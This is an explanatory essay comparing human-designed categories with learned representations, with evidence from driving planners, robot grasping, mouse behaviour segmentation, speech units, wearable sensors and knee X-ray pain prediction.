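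MoST added learned tokens to the named categories, and its baseline had no sensor features in any form. The experiment is good evidence that boxes and maps leave out useful information, but its larger limitation is that it doesn't compare two ways of dividing up the same information. A closer test would give Wayformer a plain box around every leftover clump, labeled "other object". If that recovered most of the gain, one more human-designed category would have been enough. The lidar result makes this a real possibility.

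### Planners that name nothing

MoST's forecasts were also open-loop, meaning that researchers compared them with a recording and no vehicle acted on them. Wang and colleagues criticise motion prediction research for concentrating on such tests. Planning benchmarks come closer to driving, and a group of 2026 systems called perception-free planners has done well on them without producing boxes or class names. Perception-based planners, by contrast, also learn from human labels to output things like boxes and lane maps.

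*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues) describes a planner named DrivoR that reduces four camera images to 64 tokens. The planner proposes 64 paths, predicts how each would score for safety, comfort and progress, and picks the best. Giving it all of the roughly 16,000 image tokens instead raised its validation score only from 90.0 to 90.2. Training also determined how the 64 tokens were used. The front-camera tokens concentrated on different things, including the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and road edges, while nearly all of the rear-camera tokens ended up the same.

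*Latent-WAM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 tokens for each of three cameras. During training, the network must predict how the tokens will change over the next few seconds, which pushes it to keep information about movement. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on DrivoR by hiding 30% of each image during training and training the tokens to supply enough information to reconstruct the features of the hidden parts.

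All three teams tested on NAVSIM, which uses real recordings. The planner proposes a path of a few seconds, and a program works out what would have happened if the car had followed it. The second version of the benchmark scores a path as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × [5(EP + TTC) + 2(LK + HC + EC)] / 16

The four multipliers measure whether the planner avoids at-fault collisions (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC), drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). They multiply a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC), so a zero on any multiplier makes the score zero. The first version's score, PDMS, has fewer parts. HUGSIM, a third benchmark, lets the planner steer through photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, so its mistakes affect what the cameras show next.

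| Benchmark | Perception-free | Perception-based |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | NTR 94.1, DrivoR 93.7 | DriveSuprim 93.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 (EPDMS) | NTR 90.9, Latent-WAM 89.3 | SparseDriveV2 90.1, Drive-JEPA 87.8 |
| HUGSIM, 345 scenarios | DrivoR 35.7 | UniAD 32.7 |
| HUGSIM, 436 scenarios | Latent-WAM 28.9 | UniAD 28.9 |

The perception-free planners tie or lead in every row, mostly by small margins. On the first version of NAVSIM, DrivoR was better than DriveSuprim at avoiding collisions but worse at making progress. NTR likewise scored higher than SparseDriveV2 on collision avoidance (99.4 against 98.1) and lower on progress (88.3 against 91.1).

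Latent-WAM shows the opposite pattern. It scored slightly below Drive-JEPA on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and its clearest advantage was in comfort. Its lead in the total score is also doubtful, because the table lists 87.8 for Drive-JEPA, which is lower than the published formula allows. Drive-JEPA's weighted average is 93.2, and its four multipliers fall short of 100 by a combined 4.1 points. Those shortfalls can lower the total by at most 4.1, so it should be at least 89.1. Different versions of the scoring code might explain the discrepancy, since Kirby and colleagues mention an official bug fix to the NAVSIM v2 metrics.

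The HUGSIM averages hide a consistent split by scenario difficulty. UniAD, a 2023 planner with separate parts for detection, tracking and mapping, did better than both newer, perception-free planners on medium and hard scenarios. It scored 45.8 against DrivoR's 34.6 on medium scenarios, and 27.3 against Latent-WAM's 12.2 on hard ones. The perception-free planners did better on easy and extreme scenarios. Scores from the two HUGSIM rows aren't comparable with each other, because they come from different sets of scenarios and Kirby and colleagues corrected errors in the simulator before rescoring every planner.

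### Why the rankings settle less than they seem to

These planners differ in much more than their use of named categories. In DrivoR's ablations, increasing the number of proposed paths from 1 to 64 raised the validation score from 80.1 to 90.0, and separating the part that proposes paths from the part that scores them raised it from 84.7 to 90.0. Neither change affected the number or format of the scene tokens, and both gains are far larger than most of the gaps between planners. PDM-Closed, a planner with access to the true positions of everything around it, scored 89.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, so perfect information about the named objects doesn't guarantee a high score.

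"Perception-based" is also a loose description of UniAD. It learns to detect and track objects, but its parts also pass learned embeddings to each other. A comparison with UniAD therefore mainly tests whether named categories are useful in training, not whether a planner should receive bounding boxes.

Named categories are also used to train the perception-free planners. DrivoR learns to imitate a scoring program that needs a map and the labelled positions of other road users to count collisions and departures from the road. Li and colleagues use names more directly. They prompt a segmentation model with driving-related categories, including road users, drivable areas and traffic controls, and hide the matching parts of the image more often.

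Their ablation on a Waymo planning dataset used a score based on human ratings of driving. The planner scored 7.652 without reconstruction, 7.817 when it reconstructed randomly hidden patches, and 7.974 when the named categories guided which patches were hidden. About half of the improvement therefore came from human-designed categories that the finished planner never outputs. But the same guidance added only 0.027 under a simpler training method, and in the full system it barely changed the distance between the planned and recorded paths.

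The ablation also showed that a learned scheme can produce redundant tokens. When Li and colleagues trained the tokens only on the planning task, 16 tokens per camera scored hardly better than one (7.652 against 7.567), because most of them carried nearly the same information.

### When a robot needs velocity

Explicit, human-defined quantities also win clearly in some cases. *Intercepting the Future* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that must grasp moving objects. It starts from OpenVLA, a large model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. OpenVLA acts as if the scene will stay still, but one step takes 0.17 seconds on the physical robot, and in that time an object on a conveyor belt moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 4 centimetres.

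Their addition, AHEAD, predicts what OpenVLA's image tokens will be a few steps later and gives the arm controller those instead. To do this it uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image has moved between frames. From three frames it calculates a velocity and an acceleration for each token, then extends the velocity forward with the textbook equation

Vₖ = V₀ + A · k · Δt

where V₀ is the current velocity, A the acceleration and k the number of steps ahead.

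Syed and colleagues then removed the optical flow and had the model infer motion from the tokens of the same three frames, with the same network capacity. Across four simulated tasks with objects moving at constant speed, success fell from 93.5% to 74.2%. They attribute the drop to patch size. Each token summarises a square of 16 by 16 pixels and mostly reflects what is in the square. If an object shifts by a few pixels, the token changes so little that the change is hard to tell from noise. OpenVLA's tokens come from training for a robot in a mostly still world, which did not require them to preserve precise displacement.

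However, the explicit quantity has to be accurate. Success was 68.9% with an older, hand-designed method of estimating flow and 38.5% with simple subtraction of one frame from the next, both worse than with the learned tokens alone. RAFT, the best estimator of this human-chosen quantity, is itself a trained neural network.

The equation of motion gave a similar result on tasks where objects sped up or slowed down. The success rate was 90.7% with the constant-acceleration formula, 78.7% when the model had to learn how velocity changes, and 71.7% when velocity was wrongly assumed to stay constant, although the last two figures have large uncertainty. With a correct formula, the model does not have to learn from examples a rule that holds for every object. In a simulated game where a ball bounces off pegs, the formula stops being correct at each collision, and AHEAD's success rate was only 48.6%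 even with the longest time to react.

A mostly human-designed description of the moving object did not perform best either. Syed and colleagues built a classical tracker that followed the object's centre, extrapolated its path and showed OpenVLA an image altered to place the object at its predicted position. This method averaged 86.8% on the constant-speed tasks, well ahead of the learned tokens without flow. When the instruction referred to one of several moving objects, it dropped to 33.6%, against 95.6% for AHEAD, because the tracker could not tell which one was meant. The learned tokens were therefore better for choosing what to grasp, although velocity was the right description for timing the grasp.

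### When a robot needs names

Class names can be just as useful when the task depends on what people do with an object. *FlowMaps* (Argenziano, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict where household objects will be hours later. It represents each object as a box and a class label, with 41 classes for movable things and 17 for furniture and other places to put them. Given a class and a time, such as the phone at six o'clock, the model returns a spread of likely positions. In simulated homes that were not in the training data, a robot using the model found the object at the first place it looked in 50% to 58% of searches, depending on the household's routine. The best rival method for each routine succeeded in 41% to 48%.

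The performance of a much simpler method is the clearest evidence of how much the labels contribute. This method counts how often each class of object sits on each type of furniture and uses those counts to guess positions in the new home, ignoring time and where the object was last. Given 50 guesses, it came within a metre of the object 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% for FlowMaps. FlowMaps was better at concentrating its guesses around the positions where objects turned up.

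Labels work well here because they let a model apply what it learned in one home to another. The rooms and furniture are new, but forks still go near sinks and tables. Without labels, a fork and a pencil would be two small boxes, and the model would have little besides their size and current position to work out that the fork belongs in the kitchen.

However, the experiment favours class names. The simulator uses an object's class to determine where it may go, so the label is certain to be informative. No home contains two movable objects of the same class, so the label also identifies the individual object. In a real household, two people's phones may follow different routines, and the label "phone" would not distinguish them.

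The list also leaves out relevant objects, as did the road-user classes that MoST had to supplement. Argenziano and colleagues introduce their problem with the request "help me find my glasses", but glasses are not among the 41 classes.

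## Experiments with speech, animal movement and wearable sensors

Lists of behaviours have gaps, just as lists of household objects do. Biologists who film laboratory mice usually count a few named behaviours, such as grooming and rearing (standing on the hind legs), or reduce a recording to simple measurements, such as how far the mouse ran. Datta (2019) argues in *Q&A* that human labels nearly always correspond to behaviours people already have words for. His laboratory at Harvard Medical School developed Motion Sequencing (MoSeq), which finds its own categories in recordings of mice.

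### How MoSeq finds syllables

*Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior* (Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method called MoSeq. Its categories, called syllables, are short patterns of movement that a mouse repeats.

1. A depth camera above the arena measures the height of each visible point on the mouse, 30 times a second. Software cuts the mouse out of each frame, centres it and turns it to face a standard direction. This removes the mouse's location and heading and leaves its pose.
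2. Principal component analysis compresses each image to ten numbers.
3. An autoregressive hidden Markov model divides the resulting sequence of poses into syllables.

A hidden Markov model assumes that a series of unseen states produced the data, and that the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. Here the states are syllables. "Autoregressive" means that, within a syllable, each pose follows from the last few poses by a fixed rule. In simplified form the rule is

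xₜ = A_z xₜ₋₁ + B_z xₜ₋₂ + C_z xₜ₋₃ + noise

where xₜ is the ten numbers for the pose in frame t, z is the current syllable, and A_z, B_z and C_z are tables of weights belonging to that syllable. A syllable is therefore a way of moving and not a single posture. The start of a rear, for example, has a rule under which the front of the body keeps rising.

To begin fitting, the program assigns frames to syllables at random. It then repeatedly re-estimates the rules and reassigns the frames until the rules and assignments agree well. Nobody sets the number of syllables in advance, and Datta notes that it grows with the amount of data, but less than proportionally.

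People still make some important choices, especially the timescale. Wiltschko and colleagues had noticed that a mouse's pose tends to change slowly for a few hundred milliseconds and then shift abruptly, so they tuned the model to look for segments of about that length. The model also gives each frame exactly one label, so in Datta's example, a mouse that chewed gum while walking would be performing a separate "walking and chewing gum" syllable, unrelated to the syllables for walking or chewing gum.

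Decent evidence suggests that the syllables are not an artefact of the method. The model predicted new recordings better than simpler models, including ones that used fixed poses or ignored the order of movements. When Wiltschko and colleagues gave it artificial data with no repeated units, it found no well-separated syllables. Fifteen restarts from random starting points produced very similar sets of syllables. Datta concedes that a deep neural network would almost certainly predict a mouse's movements better than MoSeq, but he chose a model whose categories a person can inspect. Researchers can watch clips of a syllable and then name it.

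### The drug study

Biologists may learn little about a mouse from a description that fits its movements well. In 2020 Datta's laboratory tested how well the syllables predicted which drug each mouse had received, a fact that doesn't depend on how anyone categorises behaviour.

The researchers injected each of 673 male mice once, with either saline or one of 15 drugs. The drugs, given in 30 combinations of drug and dose, included sedatives such as diazepam, antidepressants such as fluoxetine, antipsychotics such as haloperidol and stimulants such as methamphetamine. Each mouse then explored an empty circular arena for 20 minutes under a depth camera.

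Each mouse's syllable summary listed how often the mouse used each of the 90 most common syllables. The other summary contained measurements that laboratories usually take from video: how much time the mouse spent at each distance from the centre, each speed and each body length. The researchers also added the mouse's height, which an ordinary overhead camera can't measure. A simple linear classifier predicted which drug the mouse had received from one summary or the other, over 500 random splits that each held back a tenth of the mice for testing.

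They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision P (the share of guesses of a drug that are right) with recall R (the share of that drug's mice that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Description of behaviour | F1 |
|---|---|
| Syllables, with the drug labels shuffled | 0.05 |
| Position alone | 0.14 |
| Speed alone | 0.18 |
| Position, speed, length and height | 0.40 |
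| Syllables found in those four measurements | 0.49 |
| Syllables found in the depth images | 0.62 |

The syllables were better for identifying 14 of the 16 treatments, which included saline. They were also better for identifying the class of drug (an F1 of 0.65 against 0.42) and the exact combination of drug and dose.

Greater detail cannot explain why the syllable summary performed better. It contained only 90 numbers, while the rival summary contained 270, and changing the number of bins made no difference. Adding acceleration, heading and body shape to the rival summary did not make it perform as well either.

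The last two rows of the table tell us more about the cause. Running MoSeq on the four ordinary measurements raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.49, and using depth images instead raised it to 0.62. So about 40% of the gain came from dividing the same measurements into syllables, and about 60% came from details of posture that the measurements left out. Timing mattered for the depth images too, since a version that clustered them by pose and ignored their order scored significantly lower than MoSeq.

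The researchers suggest four reasons for the syllables' success. MoSeq takes its units from structure already in the data, lets their number grow with the variety of behaviour, and uses the order of movements to help define them. The researchers also point to earlier experiments, which found that a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum encodes which syllable a mouse is performing. The controls support the role of timing fairly directly, but they did not test the other reasons separately.

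Haloperidol, risperidone and clozapine all slow a mouse down, but at high doses the first two cause catalepsy, a rigid stillness, while clozapine sedates. The syllables distinguished the three drugs even when the mice moved at similar speeds. In mice with a mutation linked to autism, 16 syllables occurred unusually often or unusually rarely. Risperidone returned seven of them to normal and seven partly, but it also changed many others. Sulpiride corrected nearly the same syllables with fewer side effects. Speed alone would have shown only that both drugs corrected the mice's hyperactivity. The groups were tiny, though, with four mutant mice on risperidone and five on sulpiride.

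The study has limits as a test of learned categories. The researchers fitted the syllables to all the mice together, including those later used for testing, though without the drug labels. They knew which mouse had received which drug, and several had founded a company around the method. A more serious limit is that the rival summaries didn't include counts of named behaviours, such as how often each mouse groomed, reared or froze. The study therefore shows that syllables beat standard measurements, but not whether they would beat a good human-designed list of behaviours.

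### Tracking body points instead of depth

Most laboratories film mice with ordinary cameras and use software to track a few body points, such as the ears and the base of the tail. MoSeq worked badly on such data. Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, traced the problem to jitter. Even when a mouse is still, its tracked points jump slightly, by about as much as human annotators disagree on where a body part is, and MoSeq wrongly classified these jumps as changes of behaviour. Smoothing the data didn't help, because it also blurred the real changes.

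Keypoint-MoSeq solves this problem by including tracking error in its model. It estimates the mouse's true pose, the error in each tracked point and the current syllable together. If one point suddenly jumps away from the others, the model can treat the jump as an error and leave the syllable unchanged.

Weinreb and colleagues checked the new boundaries against signals they hadn't used to find them. Sudden changes in the readings from a head-mounted motion sensor tended to coincide with the start of a syllable, and dopamine in the striatum usually rose then too. With three other clustering methods (B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper), the dopamine signal was mostly flat when a new category began, and looked much the same when aligned to random moments. All four methods learn their categories from data, so the comparison isn't evidence against human labels, but it does show that some learned boundaries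 are much less arbitrary than others.

Keypoint-MoSeq also matched human labels somewhat better than its rivals. In a dataset of interacting mice, it found at least one category specific to each of three labelled behaviours (mounting, investigation and attack) in every run, while the other methods reliably found only one of the three. However, it analyses one animal at a time, which is a weakness for social behaviour. *MICE* (2026) describes a model that takes the other animals into account and that matched human labels better than Keypoint-MoSeq did on all three measures in all three datasets tested.

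Independent comparisons are less clear about which set of learned categories is best. In *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025) ran four methods on the same recordings of three mice and got 12, 24, 25 and 40 categories. Keypoint-MoSeq and B-SOiD agreed best with manual labels. B-SOiD scored highest and Keypoint-MoSeq lowest on a measure of how cleanly the categories separate. Mlost and colleagues expected Keypoint-MoSeq's low score because it groups sequences of movement instead of similar moments. Three mice is a very small sample, but the methods disagreed enough to cast doubt on the idea that the data contain a single natural set of categories.

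Human labels can help detect rare behaviours, an advantage that more data may not remove. Weinreb and colleagues warn that their method can miss especially rare behaviours, which a classifier trained on human-labelled examples could still detect. A researcher can choose to label a behaviour even if it makes up a tiny part of the recording.

### The cost of having many categories

Using many categories can make a real effect harder to detect. In *Analysis of behavioral flow resolves latent phenotypes*, von Ziegler, Roessler and colleagues (2024) compared 30 mice that had lived under chronic social stress with 29 that had not. Two classical measures separated the groups, with the stressed mice travelling further and spending more time in the centre of the arena. The researchers then divided the same behaviour into 70 learned clusters and tested each one.

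With 70 tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be positive by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence from each test. After that correction, only four clusters differed between the groups, and all four involved the centre of the arena, where the classical measures had already shown a difference. The researchers also tested 1,753 transitions between clusters, and none differed significantly after correction. In a separate check of sensitivity, the clusters did better than the classical measures before the correction and worse after it.

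Their remedy was to replace the separate tests with one. For each pair of clusters i and j, they took the average number of times that mice in a group went from i to j, and added up the differences between the groups:

D = Σᵢⱼ | m̄ᵢⱼ(stressed) − m̄ᵢⱼ(control) |

They then shuffled the mice between the groups many times to see how large D would be by chance. The true value was far outside that range. The method also detected the effect of a brief swim 45 minutes earlier, which no individual cluster or transition had shown. It found no difference when they split the control mice into two arbitrary groups.

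Even so, the learned description was not the best in every comparison. In the chronic stress experiment, a mouse's whole pattern of transitions gave more statistical power than time in the centre but less than distance moved. Stress had made the mice run more, and a person who guessed that in advance could measure it directly. Power also varied with the number of clusters and was highest at 25, out of the numbers tried between 10 and 100.

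This also helps explain why the drug study succeeded. Its classifier combined all 90 syllables to make one prediction about each mouse, so the researchers did not have to find a significant difference in each syllable.

Del Rosario Hernandez, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Combining supervised and unsupervised analyses to quantify behavioral phenotypes*, studied mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's disease, recording them for 22 hours at each of three ages. Of 67 human-defined measures, 19 differed from those of normal mice at one age or more. Of 29 syllables learned by Keypoint-MoSeq, each tested for frequency and for duration, four differed, hardly more than the three or so expected by chance from 58 uncorrected tests. Neither kind of measure separated the groups consistently at every age. However, the study was not a strong test of syllables, because they lasted two to four seconds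 on average, several times longer than the movements MoSeq was designed to find.

### Hand-written measurements against learned embeddings

The drug study compared syllables with a fairly crude summary, and a better summary might have done much better. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (Chen, 2026) tests this possibility with embeddings instead of syllables. Several research groups have trained encoders, without labels, to turn tracked body points into embeddings. Chen compared these embeddings with two descriptions that don't use a neural network.

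One description is a generic summary that takes the position and velocity of each tracked point relative to the animal's own body, adds a little information about its nearest neighbours, and calculates averages, spreads and histograms over windows from half a second to the whole clip. The other replaces the tracked points with 23 to 100 measurements that a person specified for each dataset. For pairs of mice, these include the distance between the animals, how fast each approaches the other, and whether each head points at the other. None of these measurements defines a behaviour. Both descriptions then go through principal component analysis, so that every method gives the classifier at most a fixed number of values per frame.

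Chen used a simple linear classifier and five datasets. Each dataset is scored on a different scale, so only scores in the same column below are comparable.

| Description | Mouse pairs | Mouse trios | Fly groups | Simulated player | Human motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written measurements | 80.1 | 83.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 22.1 |
| Generic summary | 79.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 66.0 | 20.9 |
| hBehaveMAE (encoder) | 75.9 | 80.3 | – | 64.7 | 16.5 |
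| BAMS (encoder) | 56.6 | – | 48.2 | 57.3 | 14.5 |
| HiDRA (encoder) | 83.2 | 75.8 | – | – | – |

Only HiDRA, an encoder built for pairs of mice, beat the hand-written measurements, and only on mouse pairs. In three of the datasets the task was to reproduce named actions, which might favour descriptions that people design. But the hand-written measurements also beat the encoders on mouse trios, where the task was to identify the mice's genetic strain and whether the lights were on, and on flies, where most tasks concerned traits such as genotype. Matching human labels therefore doesn't fully explain their success.

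Missing information about motion is part of the explanation. A linear classifier could recover about as much information about position from hBehaveMAE's embeddings as from the generic summary, but only about half as much about movement. The robot arm that had to catch moving objects had a similar problem, because its image tokens contained little information about velocity until researchers supplied it explicitly.

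The result depends heavily on the classifier, though. A linear classifier that sees one frame at a time cannot combine information over time, but the hand-built summaries already do. Chen repeated the test with a classifier that can learn patterns across frames. BAMS had trailed the generic summary by 23 points on mouse pairs, and that gap disappeared. The raw tracked points, with no summary at all, rose from 45.9 to 85.0 on mouse pairs, just above the hand-written measurements at 83.9. They also scored higher on the simulated player (83.1 against 82.4) and on human motion (23.0 against 20.9). With a capable enough classifier and enough labels, a person's choice of measurements no longer helped, although people had still chosen which body points to track.

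Having few labels did not favour the hand-built approach as clearly as the earlier theory might suggest. The generic summary outperformed hBehaveMAE once the classifier had about a tenth of the available labels, but with fewer, hBehaveMAE did better on several datasets. Its encoder had already learned from unlabelled recordings which patterns tend to occur. The summary contains no rule for turning a measurement into an answer, whereas the worked example had the rule "cyclists enter, pedestrians do not".

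Chen both designed the summaries and ran the comparison, which may have biased the results in their favour. Chen also added the information about neighbours after an earlier version had fallen behind on the fly data. However, most settings were fixed before any test scores existed, and the encoders' developers had also tuned their systems on these datasets.

### When the camera or the dataset changes

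Learned categories can change when the recording equipment does. With ordinary overhead video, Keypoint-MoSeq put all turning movements into one syllable. When Weinreb and colleagues tracked the same kind of behaviour in three dimensions, Keypoint-MoSeq divided turning into three syllables according to the position of the head, and one type of rear into six. The boundaries between syllables hardly moved in time. The finer categories may well be better, but a laboratory that buys new cameras can't simply compare its new syllable counts with its old ones, as it could with distance travelled.

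A similar problem arises when researchers refit a method to new recordings, because cluster 12 in one experiment may have no counterpart in the next. Von Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by training a neural network to recognise an existing set of 25 clusters in new videos. In tests on held-out data, the network's precision and recall exceeded 0.9 for every cluster. Keypoint-MoSeq can also apply syllables learned earlier to new recordings, but Mlost and colleagues found that VAME had no built-in way to do so.

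The HiDRA embedding beat the generic, hand-built summary by 3.5 points on pairs of mice but trailed it by 7.3 points on trios, even though its training recordings had included both datasets. HiDRA can only process two mice at a time, so Chen had to average its output over pairs for the trios. The task had also changed from naming social behaviour to identifying strain and lighting. The hand-built summary needed only minor changes to handle three mice or a group of flies.

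### Phonemes and learned units of speech

The case for human-designed categories is much stronger in speech. A phoneme is a unit of sound that can distinguish one word from another, as /p/ and /b/ distinguish "pat" from "bat". The "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air that the "p" in "spin" lacks, but English speakers count both as the same phoneme because no two English words differ only in that puff. The boundaries between phonemes therefore follow differences between words, which are what a transcript has to capture. In information bottleneck terms, linguists defined phonemes with the relevant outcome, the words spoken, already in mind.

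Speech systems can also learn without phonemes. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on recordings that have no transcripts, no list of sound units and no marks showing where one sound ends and the next begins. HuBERT makes its own units in three steps.

1. A clustering program sorts short slices of audio into groups and gives each slice the number of its group.
2. The network receives a recording with some stretches hidden.
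3. It predicts the group numbers of the hidden slices from the audio around them.

Training minimises

L = −Σ_{t∈M} log p(zₜ | x̃)

where M is the set of hidden slices, zₜ is the group number of slice t, and x̃ is the recording with its gaps. Because only hidden slices count, the network can't succeed just by recognising each sound. It has to learn which sounds tend to occur together, and so something about words. Engineers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech.

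The network is trained to predict the group numbers, but the finished recogniser works from the network's embeddings, which may be why the groups don't have to be especially good. Hsu and colleagues conclude that HuBERT depends mainly on consistent clustering, and less on the quality of the clusters. For example, if the program always split one vowel into two groups in the same way, the network could still learn from predicting them.

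Better units can still help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervision-Guided Codebooks for Masked Prediction in Speech Pre-training*, kept the method of predicting hidden slices but changed where the units came from. In one version, called PBERT, a recogniser trained on a small amount of transcribed speech labelled the remaining recordings with phonemes. In another, the researchers clustered the internal features of a network that had learned from the same transcripts. The new units reduced the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) by up to 17% compared with systems that learned without these units. That would take an error rate of 10% down to 8.3%.

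So human-designed units can make better training targets than clusters formed from sound alone. But both versions relied on transcripts, and one used learned clusters, so the gain may come as much from information about words as from the phonemes themselves.

BEST-RQ, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, assigns slices of audio to codes using a randomly generated codebook that never changes during training. Its word error rates were similar to those of earlier systems with learned units. The codebook is not based on linguistic knowledge or learned from speech, but similar slices still tend to get the same code. If random codes work about as well as learned clusters, then the benefit of this kind of training comes mostly from predicting hidden speech, and the success of a system like HuBERT is only weak evidence that its clusters are good categories.

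Random codes would probably work much worse as an intermediate representation, because a recogniser that received only the codes would lose any differences between words that the codes didn't preserve. Phonemes preserve most of those differences by design, although they discard tone of voice and the speaker's identity.

Chen's animal experiments include a similar comparison between trained models and versions with random weights. On mouse pairs, with the more capable classifier, trained BAMS was not clearly better than its random version, so a good score from a learned embedding does not by itself prove that the learning was responsible. Training did improve hBehaveMAE well beyond its random version.

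### Daily measures from watches

Smartwatches use a different kind of human-designed quantity. Their software turns raw signals from motion and pulse sensors into measures people can understand, such as steps per hour. Most large health models for wearables have learned from the raw signals, but Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained Apple's model on these behavioural measures. They had more than 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 people, an average of nearly two years each.

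Erturk and colleagues argue for using behavioural measures because a pulse sensor records changes within a single heartbeat, while many health conditions affect how a person moves and sleeps over days or weeks. Behavioural measures already describe those longer periods, in quantities chosen for their relevance to health. They tested the model on 57 health-related tasks, and it did especially well on those driven by behaviour, such as predicting sleep. It did better still when they combined it with learned representations of the raw signals.

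The improvement from combining the two sources implies that each had information the other lacked. It doesn't show that human-designed measures are better than learned ones for the same data, because steps and pulse waves come from different sensors and describe different things. Apple's model is also a hybrid, since people chose its input quantities and training determined which patterns in them mattered.

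Learned representations are attractive here because medical labels are scarce. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), which introduces a model called SensorFM, points out that health outcomes are expensive to record and often impossible to add to old sensor data. A model that doesn't need labels can learn from all of these recordings. However, most hand-built measures, such as step counts, don't need medical labels either, so the scarcity is a reason to learn from unlabelled data but doesn't settle whether the input should be raw signals or step counts.

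### Which tasks suited which description

The drug study and Chen's experiments used very different human-designed descriptions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The drug study's measurements recorded how much time a mouse spent at each speed or height, but not the order of events. Chen's descriptions kept details of posture and movement over several timescales, much the same information that gave the syllables their advantage. The learned scheme did best when the standard measurements missed important information, and much of its advantage could disappear when a person added that information.

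Human-designed descriptions worked best when people already knew what mattered. Distance travelled was a good measure of chronic stress because stressed mice ran more, and phonemes suit transcription because they distinguish one word from another. Such knowledge was especially useful when researchers had few animals or a classifier too simple to find patterns over time. Researchers had less of it for the drugs, whose effects included small posture changes that nobody had thought to measure.

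To settle most of this, someone could give the same classifier three descriptions of the 673 drugged mice: their syllables, Chen's hand-written measurements, and counts of named behaviours such as grooming and rearing. The data from the drug study are public.

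## Medical studies that compare expert grades with learned scores

Medical researchers have compared a grade that doctors designed with a score that a neural network learned. They applied both to the same knee X-rays and checked each against the pain that patients reported.

The Kellgren–Lawrence grade, named after the two people who published it in 1957, sorts knee X-rays into five levels, from 0 (no sign of osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe), based on visible changes such as bony spurs and a narrower space between the bones. Many people have much more or much less pain than their grade would suggest. Readers also disagree about which grade to give. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) reports reliability between readers of 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

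The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public US study of 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 with or at risk of knee osteoarthritis. In *Machine-learning, MRI bone shape and important clinical outcomes in osteoarthritis*, Bowes, Kacena and colleagues (2020) explain that two expert readers graded each X-ray and a panel settled their disagreements. The learned score was therefore compared with a more careful grade than most clinics produce.

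### Training on pain instead of grades

Patients in the study rated their knee pain on a scale from 100 (none) to 0 (extreme). Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than other patients, a large gap given the standard deviation of 16.2. Their knees might have been in worse condition, or something outside the knee, such as stress, might have made the same damage hurt more. Earlier research favoured the second explanation because the gap barely shrank when researchers compared people with the same grade. But that reasoning holds only if the grade captures everything in a knee that causes pain, and doctors developed the grade in white British populations.

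In 2021 a team of computer scientists, economists and a health researcher published a different approach, in which they trained a network to predict pain directly from the X-ray. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 2,877 patients. They tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients, whom they had set aside before any analysis.

Training minimised

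(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the patient's pain score, each Cⱼ is one of 19 features that radiologists had recorded (including the grade), hats mark the network's predictions, and λ sets how much the features count. Human-designed categories therefore helped to train the learned score. The finished network received only the image, and the researchers used only its prediction of pain.

To measure how much of a gap each description accounted for, they fitted the equation

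pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where b is the gap that remains between two groups of patients whose knees look equally bad. "Severity" was either the grade or the learned score. They first matched each of the five grades to the pain level that best fitted it, so the grade didn't lose simply because it used a different scale.

| Gap in pain (points) | No adjustment | Same grade | Same learned score |
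|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, compared with 43% for the learned score. The learned score also predicted more of the variation in pain, with an R² of 0.16 (16% of the variation) compared with 0.10 for the grade.

Both R² values are low. With a standard deviation of 16.2 points, the typical error is about 14.9 points for the learned score and 15.4 for the grade, so the learned score's advantage for any one patient is about half a point. The score is much more informative about averages across groups. It also helped predict later pain. Among patients who reported the same pain at the start, those whose learned score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

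### New boundaries or just more levels

Most of the learned score's advantage came from sorting the knees differently, rather than from its finer scale. The learned score can take any value, while the grade has only five, so the researchers cut the score into five levels, each containing as many knees as the corresponding grade. R² fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, and the five-level score still reduced the racial gap 4.5 times as much as the grade did. The five-level score and the grade put a knee at the same level only 49% of the time. This result in real patients shows the same effect as the worked example with pedestrians and cyclists.

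Simply reweighting the signs that radiologists already record, such as giving bony spurs more weight than the grade does, can't explain the network's result. The 19 recorded features together explained 73% of the variation in the learned score, but when the researchers held those features constant, the score predicted pain as strongly as before (its coefficient was 0.95, compared with 0.94 without this adjustment).

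However, radiologists may already know some of what makes up the remaining 27%. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of the features only for people who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the 27% could be ordinary signs that nobody recorded, or combinations of known signs that a linear formula misses.

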